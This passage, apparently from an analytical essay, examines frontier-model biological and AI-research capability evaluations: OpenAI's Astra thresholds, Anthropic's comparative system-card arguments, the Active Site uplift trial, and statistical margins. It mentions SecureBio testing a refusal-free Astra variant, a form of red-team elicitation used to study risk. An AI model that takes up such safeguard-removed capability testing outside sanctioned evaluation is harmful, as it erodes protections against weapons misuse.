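Sampling error is probably a smaller weakness here than elicitation or the choice of margin. In one of the four evaluations, Astra predicted how well 1,100 variants of a virus shell would assemble. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, below the threshold of 0.6. If the variants count as independent, the 95% upper bound is about 0.56, so the result would pass a one-sided margin test. But better elicitation might have raised the score, and 0.6 may not be the right margin. OpenAI calls such thresholds preliminary and based this one on expert guidance.

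OpenAI is more cautious about the High level in biology. Astra exceeded the thresholds in three of four evaluations, and OpenAI is treating it as High as a precaution, but says laboratory studies may change this conclusion.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards often argue from a comparison between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the model does not cross the threshold for automating AI research, because it scored below Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This argument is sensible if the stronger model lacks the capability, and it requires no new margin. But any doubt about the verdict on Mythos 5 carries over to Sonnet 5. On biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic calls Sonnet 5's help to less capable actors "limited"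 and says this is uncertain.

Anthropic states that Claude Opus 5 "does not cross" the threshold for AI research. This is a stronger claim than "we found no sign that it crosses", and readers need the margin, the number of trials and the quality of the elicitation to judge whether the evidence supports it. Kaur reviewed nine documents that developers published between 2023 and 2025 and found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly the trials were correlated.

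### Why a null result does not carry over to newer models

The Active Site trial tested the models of mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. Participants got GPT-5 only on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. The upper limit of 2.62 on the uplift ratio therefore applies to those models, as used by those participants. More participants would have made the limit more precise but provided no data on models developed later.

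Applying the result to a later model requires assuming that the later model is no more helpful, but later models are usually expected to be more helpful. If capabilities only grow from one model to the next, a null result for a new model also covers older ones, but not the reverse. Anthropic's comparison of Sonnet 5 with Mythos 5 supports this kind of inference because the reference model, Mythos 5, is the stronger of the two. A comparison of a 2026 model with the models in the Active Site trial would not, because the reference models would be the older ones.

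The same applies to a prior that a company builds from earlier tests. If weaker models produced the 99 failures behind a Beta(1, 99) prior, the company is counting those failures as evidence that its new model lacks the capability, even though the new model might have passed the same attempts.

People also get better at using models. Hong and colleagues report that 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image for the model to analyse, and that many struggled to get correct DNA sequences and reagents from it. Heavier users were no more successful at cell culture, so more use alone may not be enough, but better training or software could change the trial's result even with the same models. Hong and colleagues point to newer biology tools that make fewer errors in sequence analysis, and warn against treating their trial as an estimate of the worst case.

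A higher test score doesn't show that a model would help novices do laboratory work either. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, found that a version of Astra without refusals reached 83% of the published performance when it rebuilt biological AI models from research papers, compared with 69% for its predecessor. On a test of knowledge about human pathogens, Astra did about as well as its predecessor. But in the Active Site trial, models that did well on biology benchmarks did not detectably help novices complete the core laboratory sequence. Developers also have to renew their tests. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence that Claude Mythos 5.1 can't replace the rare expertise needed for a novel biological or chemical weapon, knew of no automated evaluation for that threshold newer than one from May 2026.
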